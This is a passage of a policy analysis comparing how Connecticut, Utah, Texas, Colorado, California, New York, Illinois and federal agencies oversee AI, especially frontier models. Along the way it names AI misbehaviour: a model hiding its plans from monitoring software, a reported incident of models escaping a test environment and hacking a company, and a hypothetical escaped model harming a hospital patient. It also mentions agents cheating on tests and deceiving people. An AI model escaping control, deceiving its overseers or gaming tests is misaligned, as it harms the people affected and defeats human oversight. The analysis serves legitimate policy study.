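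- It requires no audits. Section 33 creates the pilot program for independent verification organizations, which will approve up to five private assessors from July 2027, but developers may choose whether to take part. Each assessor proposes which risks to check and what level of risk is acceptable, so catastrophic risk may or may not be among them. A developer can use a favorable assessment as evidence if someone sues it over an injury the assessment covers, but not against the attorney general.
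- It gives no one the power to stop a model. The attorney general can seek a court order to enforce the rules on retaliation, the anonymous channel and employee notices. A model can be extremely dangerous without violating any of them.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out a model evading its developer's control, which Morrison Foerster identifies as a difference from California and New York. An employee whose job is to prevent loss of control can be a covered employee, but the catastrophic-risk rule protects a report about loss of control only if the employee can connect it to one of the listed kinds of incident.

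### An example: an employee reports a dangerous model

Suppose that in February 2027 a safety tester at a developer with $2 billion in revenue finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making and spreading a lethal virus. The help goes well beyond what is publicly available. Her managers plan to release the model in March anyway.

1. The tester's job is to assess catastrophic risks, so she is a covered employee. The danger also fits the definition, since a single release of the virus could kill more than 50 people.
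2. She reports it through the anonymous channel. The act sets no deadline for the company to respond.
3. The company gives her updates. The act assumes that the company will investigate, but does not expressly order it to do so or to delay the release in the meantime.
4. The report goes to the officers and directors. If they received the last set of reports in late January, they may not see hers until late April, a month after the release.
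5. The directors decide what to do. They may withdraw the model, add safeguards or leave it on the market. Nothing in the act requires them to tell the state.

No Connecticut official learns of the danger at any of these steps. The attorney general could discover that a company has no anonymous channel and sue it, but the act does not require a company with a working channel to send the state the reports it receives, or even a count of them.

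The tester can contact the attorney general. The general whistleblower statute may not protect her, because it covers reports of suspected violations of law, and releasing a dangerous model does not in itself violate this act. She has a better argument under the rule for covered employees, which does not specify who must receive the report. After receiving her report, the attorney general would have no power under section 2 to inspect the model or take it off the market, but could warn federal officials or look for a violation of another law.

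The state might also find out if the company fired her and she complained. The attorney general could then sue over the company's retaliation policy. The danger she reported would probably come up in the case, but the model might have been on sale for months by then.

Her position would be weaker if she had found that the model hides its plans from the company's monitoring software. The act does not list evading control as an incident, so section 2's rule for covered employees would apply to her report only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the deception created a risk of a weapon, a cyberattack or a serious crime on the required scale. She could use the anonymous channel on weaker evidence, as long as she believed in good faith that such a danger existed.

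## AI councils and policy offices in other states

Connecticut's working group will disband soon after it reports. Utah has a standing office that signs agreements with companies, while Texas has a standing council that can only advise. Colorado wrote rules on automated decisions and left enforcement to its attorney general.

### Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy

The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and placed it in the state's Department of Commerce, whose executive director appoints the office's director. The office runs a research program called the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory and reports to a legislative committee before November 30 each year. It can make rules only for companies in the laboratory, under the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026). The amendments gave the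 office new tools, including a "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how an existing rule applies to a product without waiving the rule. They did not provide new funding.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy picks a few subjects to study each year and lists them in its *Policy Work*. It began in 2024 with chatbots that people use for mental health support, and its findings helped shape a 2025 law on those chatbots. Its 2025 work on the origin of images and recordings contributed to a 2026 law on deepfakes. The 2026 subjects are health care, liability, and AI agents that make bookings, buy things or move money for someone. Frontier models and catastrophic risk are not on the list.

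On November 24, 2026, the office posted a draft bill on clinical AI, written with Representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's publication on AI in medicine, describes the draft. An AI system could treat patients without a clinician's prior review only under an agreement with the state. The review would have to cover the specific output for the specific patient. Checking a sample would not count, and neither would a review by a clinician with too many outputs to judge each one. Whoever controls a system that acts before review, including its developer, could be sued for malpractice like a health care provider.

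### How a sandbox works: the prescription pilot

In a regulatory sandbox, a company applies for temporary relief from a rule, tests its product under agreed limits and reports the results. Utah's best-known sandbox agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for $4 each. Texas, Arizona and Delaware also have sandbox frameworks, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

1. **Application.** A company sends a short proposal and then a long one, which can exceed 50 pages, as set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. It must show that it has the skill and money to run the test, that the benefits may outweigh the risks, that it can monitor those risks, and that the test is suitably small. Doctronic argued that routine refills take up physicians' time in a state short of primary care.
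2. **Signature.** The office cannot grant relief alone. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign, which in this case meant the director of the Division of Professional Licensing. The parties signed in October 2025, although the published text still bears the title Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).
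3. **Relief.** The division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorize renewals without a professional license, or against physicians merely for lending their names to them. It also excused the AI service from the usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Other laws still apply, and an injured patient can still sue.
4. **Limits.** The AI may renew only medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The approved list has about 190 medicines and no controlled substances.
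5. **Stages.** Physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterward. The AI then works alone, referring cases to a clinician when its own rules call for it. The company needs the office's approval to leave the first stage.
6. **Reports.** Every month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with it. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns about, and it owes a final report within 30 days of the end.
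7. **End.** The first term lasts 12 months. The law now allows two extensions of 12 months each, so relief can last three years at most. The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rules apply again.

Few results are available so far. According to company data that journalists obtained, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. The state was still checking the company's results in the fall, with the help of ten volunteer clinicians. In 13 of the renewals they examined, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. That number is hard to interpret without the total they reviewed.

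Slides that Utah prepared for its medical board report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. However, a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* points out that public documents do not show whether the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some of the listed medicines, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, need blood tests to be used safely. If the reviewers saw only what the AI saw, they could agree with it and still miss a problem that a blood test would show.

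Physicians on Utah's medical licensing board objected to the pilot. The board's head told the Associated Press that members learned of it from news reports in January. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, also reported that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing the program. Eleven of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter of concern, and the members asked for a halt. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued.

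Utah tightened its supervision. The medical board now has an AI working group that comments on proposals, and outside evaluators will vet new ones, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To leave the first stage, Doctronic now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total. The office also removed two drugs from the list. These changes are sensible, but the state made some of them after patients had started using the service.

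Utah expanded the program in October 2026 by approving three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). One company in the sandbox, Nolla Health, may diagnose and treat mild acne. Two physicians must approve each of its prescriptions at first, and a severe adverse event would return the service to full human review. Doctronic's first term was due to end in October, but Nonalgorithmic still described its pilot as running on December 1.

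Few state AI bodies have anything like the Utah office's power to end a pilot, but that power applies only to companies that need relief from a state rule. Doctronic needed an agreement because Utah reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Training a frontier model requires no Utah license, so a developer has no reason to apply for an agreement that the office could later end.

### Councils and task forces

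Texas has created several AI bodies with similar names. The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, whose statute took effect on January 1, 2026, has seven public members. The governor appoints three, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. The governor also picks one of the seven as chair. Members serve staggered four-year terms, according to the Texas Legislature.

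An earlier Texas council, created by a 2023 law, was closer to a study group. It also had seven members: a state representative, a senator, the head of the state's technology agency and four experts the governor appointed. GovTech reported that the council was to assess whether the state government needed an AI code of ethics, review agencies' automated decision systems and recommend changes.

Another body advises on how Texas agencies use AI. Governor Greg Abbott named six state officials and two business executives to it, according to StateScoop's *Texas governor names AI advisory board members*. It guides the government's own purchases and projects and does not supervise AI companies, although the article calls it an "AI oversight board".

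Vermont also began with the state's own use of AI. A 2022 law created a Division of Artificial Intelligence in the state's technology agency and a council to advise its director. The division must keep an inventory of the automated decision systems that agencies use, which the state needs in order to know which systems to review.

Washington's 2024 law created a temporary task force in the attorney general's office to study a wider range of subjects, covering both public and private uses of AI. Its final report was due in July 2026. Being in the attorney general's office did not give the task force power to sue. The Vermont council and the Washington task force are both scheduled to end in mid-2027, so both should still have existed in late 2026, after the due date for Washington's final report.

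### Colorado: rules for decisions about people

Colorado is the leading example of a state that regulates AI according to the decisions it affects. Its 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence major decisions about a person's education, job, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

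Developers and deployers of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. A deployer would also have had to assess its system's impact and tell people when it was using the system to make decisions about them. Someone who received an unfavorable decision would have had a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. Only the attorney general could have enforced the law, so a rejected applicant could not have sued under it.

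These duties were due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed them to June 30, 2026. In its 2026 session, before the state had enforced the original rules, the legislature rewrote the law as Senate Bill 26-189. The new version still focuses on decisions about people, and the attorney general still enforces it.

This design classifies a system's danger by what the system decides, regardless of how much computing went into training it. A small model that screens tenants can fall under the rules because it affects who gets a home, while the most capable model in the world might not if its developer kept it in-house to write code. The attorney general could act against a lender that used a frontier model to reject applicants unlawfully, but this law provides no way to examine whether the same model could help someone make a weapon.

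### The designs compared

| Body | Main subjects | Highest power | Is frontier risk named in the mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | AI in use, especially in health care | End a company's sandbox agreement | No |
| Texas Artificial Intelligence Council | AI policy, innovation and compliance | Recommend | No |
| Texas council under the 2023 law | State agencies' use of AI | Recommend | No |
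| Texas advisory board | State agencies' use of AI | Advise | No |
| Vermont advisory council | State government's use of AI | Advise | No |
| Washington task force | Public and private uses of AI | Recommend | No |
| Colorado attorney general, under the AI law | Major decisions about people | Sue | No |

Bodies with broad mandates may still be able to consider frontier risk. Washington's task force, for example, could discuss it as part of its work on public safety. But none of these bodies is required to consider it, and one with a deadline will probably start with its assigned subjects.

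### Why states focus on consumers and workers

Legislators can see these harms in their own states. Witnesses told Texas lawmakers that unchecked AI systems could compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make wrong decisions that hurt consumers, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of its 2025 act. In Utah, KSL's *The trust factor* traces the state's interest in AI to its legal battles with TikTok, Meta and Snap, which Margaret Woolley Busse led as head of the Commerce Department. The state's AI office chose mental health chatbots as its first subject because residents were already confiding in them. Until a frontier model causes a catastrophe, there are no comparable local victims to testify about one.

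States also already have legal authority over these subjects. They license doctors and enforce consumer protection law, so they can often adapt an existing rule. Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's AI office, made this argument about the prescription pilot in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, saying of the boundaries between professions that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time". No state agency has similar experience deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release.

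Limited technical staff is a plausible third reason, although the evidence for it is indirect. Utah needed volunteer clinicians to check a refill service, and Connecticut's attorney general received no money for the seven employees that the 2026 act calls for. Testing whether a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon would take rarer skills, secure facilities and the developer's cooperation.

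A state can collect information about frontier risk without testing models itself. A 2026 Utah bill, the AI Transparency Act, would have required the largest frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. According to the Better Utah Institute's summary, they would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the danger was imminent. The office would have assessed the regulation of these models every year and recommended legislation, according to the bill's text. It currently has none of these duties. A small staff could have received the reports but might have struggled to judge whether they were accurate.

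## State laws that reach frontier developers: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws much like the one Utah considered. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. All three require frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to a state agency. That agency is the state's emergency agency in California and Illinois, and the regulator of banks and insurers in New York.

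### Trusting developers, then checking

The laws let companies choose their own safety measures. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains this choice by noting that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in poor policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California therefore collects evidence first. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design the safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims.

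California and New York both dropped requirements for outside evaluation as their bills advanced. A July 2025 version of SB 53 required developers to hire outside evaluators, but the final text only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used them. New York's bill initially had a similar requirement but lost it after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature rewrite it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version she signed in March 2026 closely follows California's law.

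### What developers must do

All three acts set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers must publish a safety framework, for which the acts list the same ten topics. These include the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards that would follow, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used in-house gets around the company's oversight.

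The state can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. For example, if a company's framework promises to keep a model in-house until it passes a certain test, the state can enforce that promise. However, the acts set no minimum standard for the promises, so a cautious company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little. A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It could drop a promise on March 1, release the model on March 2 and publish the explanation on March 31.

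When a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report on matters such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results. A model that is never released needs no transparency report, and the state receives only the confidential summary of any internal-use risk assessment, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but New York and Illinois have to agree to it.

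Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they spoke reasonably and in good faith.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (frameworks and audits from 2028) |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
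| Reporting deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
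| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Developers pay for the office | No | Yes | Yes |
| First public summary of incidents due | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

All frontier developers must report incidents, but these penalties apply only to large ones. A company with $400 million in revenue that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but owes no penalty under any of the three acts.

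### California: the Office of Emergency Services

The Office of Emergency Services coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it must set up one channel for incident reports and another for the confidential summaries about internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only the companies' reports.

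The office or the attorney general may then send an incident report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized totals, so outsiders had no official count of incidents in the law's first year.

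SB 53 creates no new unit for this work, sets aside no money for it and charges developers no fee. The office has since hired at least one person with relevant expertise, Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report with Ziosi while at the University of Oxford.

California protects covered employees when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, although it receives the companies' incident reports, so an employee who contacts that office might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

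California's protections for whistleblowers are stronger and broader than Connecticut's. A large developer must give monthly updates to an employee who reports anonymously. An employee who sues only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway.

### New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services

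New York's law gives its office more discretion. The New York State Senate's text allows the office to consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers provide more information after an incident or send their frameworks directly to the state. A rule requiring follow-up information could matter because an initial incident report can be very short. The power to make rules "to implement" the act probably doesn't extend to setting safety standards for models.

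The office may share incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. It must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so from 2027 the public will be able to see which companies accept that the law covers them. Developers must file these statements every two years, or sooner if the information changes.

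The act does not specify whether each large developer's share of the office's costs depends on the company's size, and it sets no minimum number of staff for the office. After Hochul signed the original bill, the law firm Davis Polk described the office as "as-yet-unnamed". The Department of Financial Services can now regulate large AI developers that have nothing to do with finance, as Alston & Bird points out. It may have to hire people who understand frontier models, because experience with banks will not help much in judging whether a model has escaped its developer's control.

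The RAISE Act is narrower in that it applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

### Illinois: an emergency agency and a private auditor

In Illinois, incident reports go to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, and both must review them. The attorney general, who can sue, therefore does not have to wait for another office to forward the reports. Large developers must also file an annual disclosure statement and pay a fee toward the cost of administering the act. The version the state Senate passed also lets employees report dangers to the agency, which California's list omits (Illinois General Assembly).

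The yearly audit is the main difference from the other two laws. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may limit note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

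The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework is good enough, so a company that carefully follows a weak framework could receive a clean report. But an audit could reveal a problem the company had not disclosed, such as skipping a safety test it had promised to run.

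Illinois also goes further than California and New York in accepting federal rules in place of its own. Those two states may let a developer meet an equivalent federal rule instead of their incident-reporting duty, though New York would still receive copies of the reports. Illinois would treat such a developer as complying with the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits.

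The law firm Latham & Watkins confirms that the attorney general alone enforces the Illinois act's civil penalties.

### What the California law missed in 2026

By December 2026, only California's law had been in effect long enough to be tested by a real incident. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. It was one of several incidents that year. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also covers incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta.

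California concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the hack under SB 53, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The act recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to a model's weights, or theft of or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
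- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A hack that injures nobody does not meet the loss-of-control definition, however far the model gets. It might count as deception, but only if it also showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did. New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines but adopted the same four definitions, so they would not have received a mandatory report about this kind of hack either.

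State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now regards the narrower law as a mistake, Pho reported. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order did not change SB 53's definitions, which only the legislature can amend.

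Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sent OpenAI subpoenas, a tool that SB 53 does not provide, and on November 16 he announced a lawsuit against the company. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that it answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, but withheld the full list of incidents it knew about. CyberScoop was still seeking OpenAI's response when it published the story.

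CyberScoop did not report whether the suit relies on SB 53, but in principle it could. If OpenAI's framework promised safeguards for internal testing and the company did not use them, the attorney general could seek a penalty even though the hack itself was not reportable. But if the complaint is accurate, four months after the hack the attorney general was still trying to find out what had happened. An earlier incident report would have given investigators a date and a description to start from, though it would not have proved negligence.

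New York and Illinois had nothing comparable to enforce, since no developer owed either state an incident report before 2027.

### One loss-of-control incident in three states

Suppose that in March 2028, when all three laws are fully in effect, a developer with $2 billion in revenue uses an unreleased model to write software at its offices in California, New York and Illinois. The model escapes its restricted environment and breaks into a hospital's computer network.

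1. Hour 0: The model gets out, and nobody at the company notices. Each state can read the company's framework and has its latest summary of internal risks, which may be nearly three months old. New York and Illinois also have a list of contacts at the company. Officials have no reason to call, and the acts give them nothing to order.
2. Hour 8: Engineers discover the escape and cannot stop the model. It is copying hospital files, but nobody is hurt. Unless the model's deception meets the fourth definition, the company does not have to report the escape to any of the three states. No state can order it to shut down its other copies of the model.
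3. Hour 24: The company learns that the model has disabled the hospital's medication records and that a patient has received a harmful dose. Loss of control has now caused bodily injury, so the incident is reportable in every state. Officials still know nothing unless the company or the hospital chooses to tell them.
4. Hour 48: If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must have told an appropriate authority by now. That could be the police, who may know little about AI, and the acts do not require the police to alert the state's AI office. The police may use their ordinary powers, but the acts add none.
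5. Hour 96: The 72-hour deadline expires in New York and Illinois. Officials there now have the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. They can pass this on and ask questions, but they cannot use the acts to demand the model's logs or take it offline.
6. Day 16: California's deadline arrives, 12 days after the other two. The Office of Emergency Services can pass the report on, but it cannot order the company to do anything about the model.

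The most important gap is at hour 8, when a warning could still have protected the patient. If the hospital had known then that an AI model was in its network, it might have switched to paper records. The 24-hour rule applies only to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk, and an escape usually counts as one only after it has hurt someone.

New York's office may share reports with other government bodies, so it could shorten California's delay by forwarding the report it receives. The company could also report early in every state, and a responsible one probably would. If neither happens, the last state to receive a report might learn of the incident from the news.

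Each attorney general could later seek a penalty if the company reported late or failed to follow its framework. The Illinois auditor might find that the company had skipped a promised safeguard, but perhaps not until the next yearly audit. The public would see an anonymized entry in each state's next annual report.

### Can any of the three states block or withdraw a model?

None of the acts lets an official refuse permission for a model because it is dangerous, delay its release or withdraw it. New York and Illinois come closest by requiring a current disclosure statement, but a company with an extremely dangerous model can still file one.

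In New York, a company that refused to file would break the law from its first day of operation. Daily fines would add up to $365,000 a year, and the office could also collect the company's unpaid share. The attorney general could sue the company for up to $1 million for failing to submit a required document. Together, a year of fines and the maximum penalty would come to $1,365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company with $2 billion in revenue. The act does not expressly authorize the office to stop the company's work.

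A company might promise in its framework to shut down a model that escapes. If it broke that promise, the attorney general could seek money for the violation, but the acts do not provide for a court order requiring the shutdown. The acts preserve duties under other laws, so a state could still ask a court to restrain the company on another legal ground. That would take time, and the state would need evidence that it may not have obtained under these acts.

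### The sponsors' call to slow down

On September 3, 2026, the lead sponsors of the three laws called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the laws do not require. Under the proposal, set out in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the companies would negotiate joint limits on the pace of frontier development, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. The limits would last until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

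The signatories were Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California. They cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They wrote that coordinated efforts to set the pace are "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

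The statement implies that the sponsors do not expect their laws to prevent a catastrophe. When Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, the Illinois Senate Democrats quoted Edly-Allen describing it as "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Two months later she signed a statement that relied on the companies for the decisive safeguard. The two positions are compatible if she sees the law as useful but insufficient. The three laws require developers to publish documents, but none limits how fast a company may train its next model.

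The sponsors called their laws the three strongest of their kind in any state "(so far)" and wrote that a pacing agreement should not replace state, federal or international action. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Their statement does not include a specific limit, a named verifier or a penalty for breaking the agreement.

If a large developer included a pacing commitment in its published framework as a way to manage catastrophic risk, breaking it could violate the law in all three states once the Illinois framework rules start in 2028. California could seek up to $1 million in penalties, which might not deter a company that expected to earn far more by releasing a model first. The company could also amend its framework before speeding up, and would then have 30 days to publish its reasons.

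## Federal oversight today and the case for an independent agency

No federal agency has a legal duty to supervise frontier developers. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used an export law to make a company withdraw two models, which no official can do under the California, New York or Illinois acts. Federal tools designed specifically for AI are much milder, consisting mainly of a small center that tests models when companies agree and an executive order that invites companies to offer early access.

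### Testing by agreement

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. At the time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies wanted a place to have their models checked, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes.

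According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the center focuses on, but does not list loss of control. If the center's testers found that a model gave expert-level help with a lethal virus, they could tell the developer and other agencies, but they could not order the developer to fix the model or hold it back.

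NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing the results or cover every frontier developer.

CAISI lost two leaders in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but changed its mind while he was still onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It then picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been filling in since.

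Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Lutnick in August to explain these departures. His letter, summarized in *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), cited reports that the White House had ousted both men, that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements, and that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments.

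By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring more prominence and money to the center, whose budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

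Congress has never written CAISI into law, so the center has little protection against such changes. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have done so and let the center oversee outside audits, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, would give most of that work to a new Commerce Department office.

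### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework, which was to work as follows:

1. The government develops a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codes, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
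2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that, for example, they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may happen well before the public release. An earlier draft of the order provided for up to 90 days, according to Akin Gump.

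The order sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part, and it provides no new funding. It also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers might decline to participate, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

The order also defines "covered" models only by their cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall outside the framework. The order does not mention CAISI, whose subjects include biological risk. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST's director.

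The administration finished the framework in early August but declined to make it public, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what participating companies have agreed to do.

### The export-control action of June 12

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its less restricted public version, Fable 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

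Export law can apply to people inside the United States through "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in the same building, the law treats this as an export to France. A rule that covers every foreign national is thus very hard to follow for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because most of them have never had their nationality verified.

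Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they wrote that the department had apparently sent an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a license for a particular product. The department can send such a letter without first writing a general rule.

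The regulation they cited concerns an unacceptable risk of "military intelligence end use". That is an odd fit for the narrow potential jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) that Anthropic described. The representatives asked for the factual basis. They also asked whether models from other companies had the same capability, whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access.

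Lutnick lifted the license requirement in a letter dated June 30, 18 days after imposing it (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1 (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). According to The Decoder, Anthropic also promised government partners pre-release access to models that advance capabilities in security-sensitive areas, much the same access that the executive order had sought on a voluntary basis.

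### Did a voluntary system become a licensing system?

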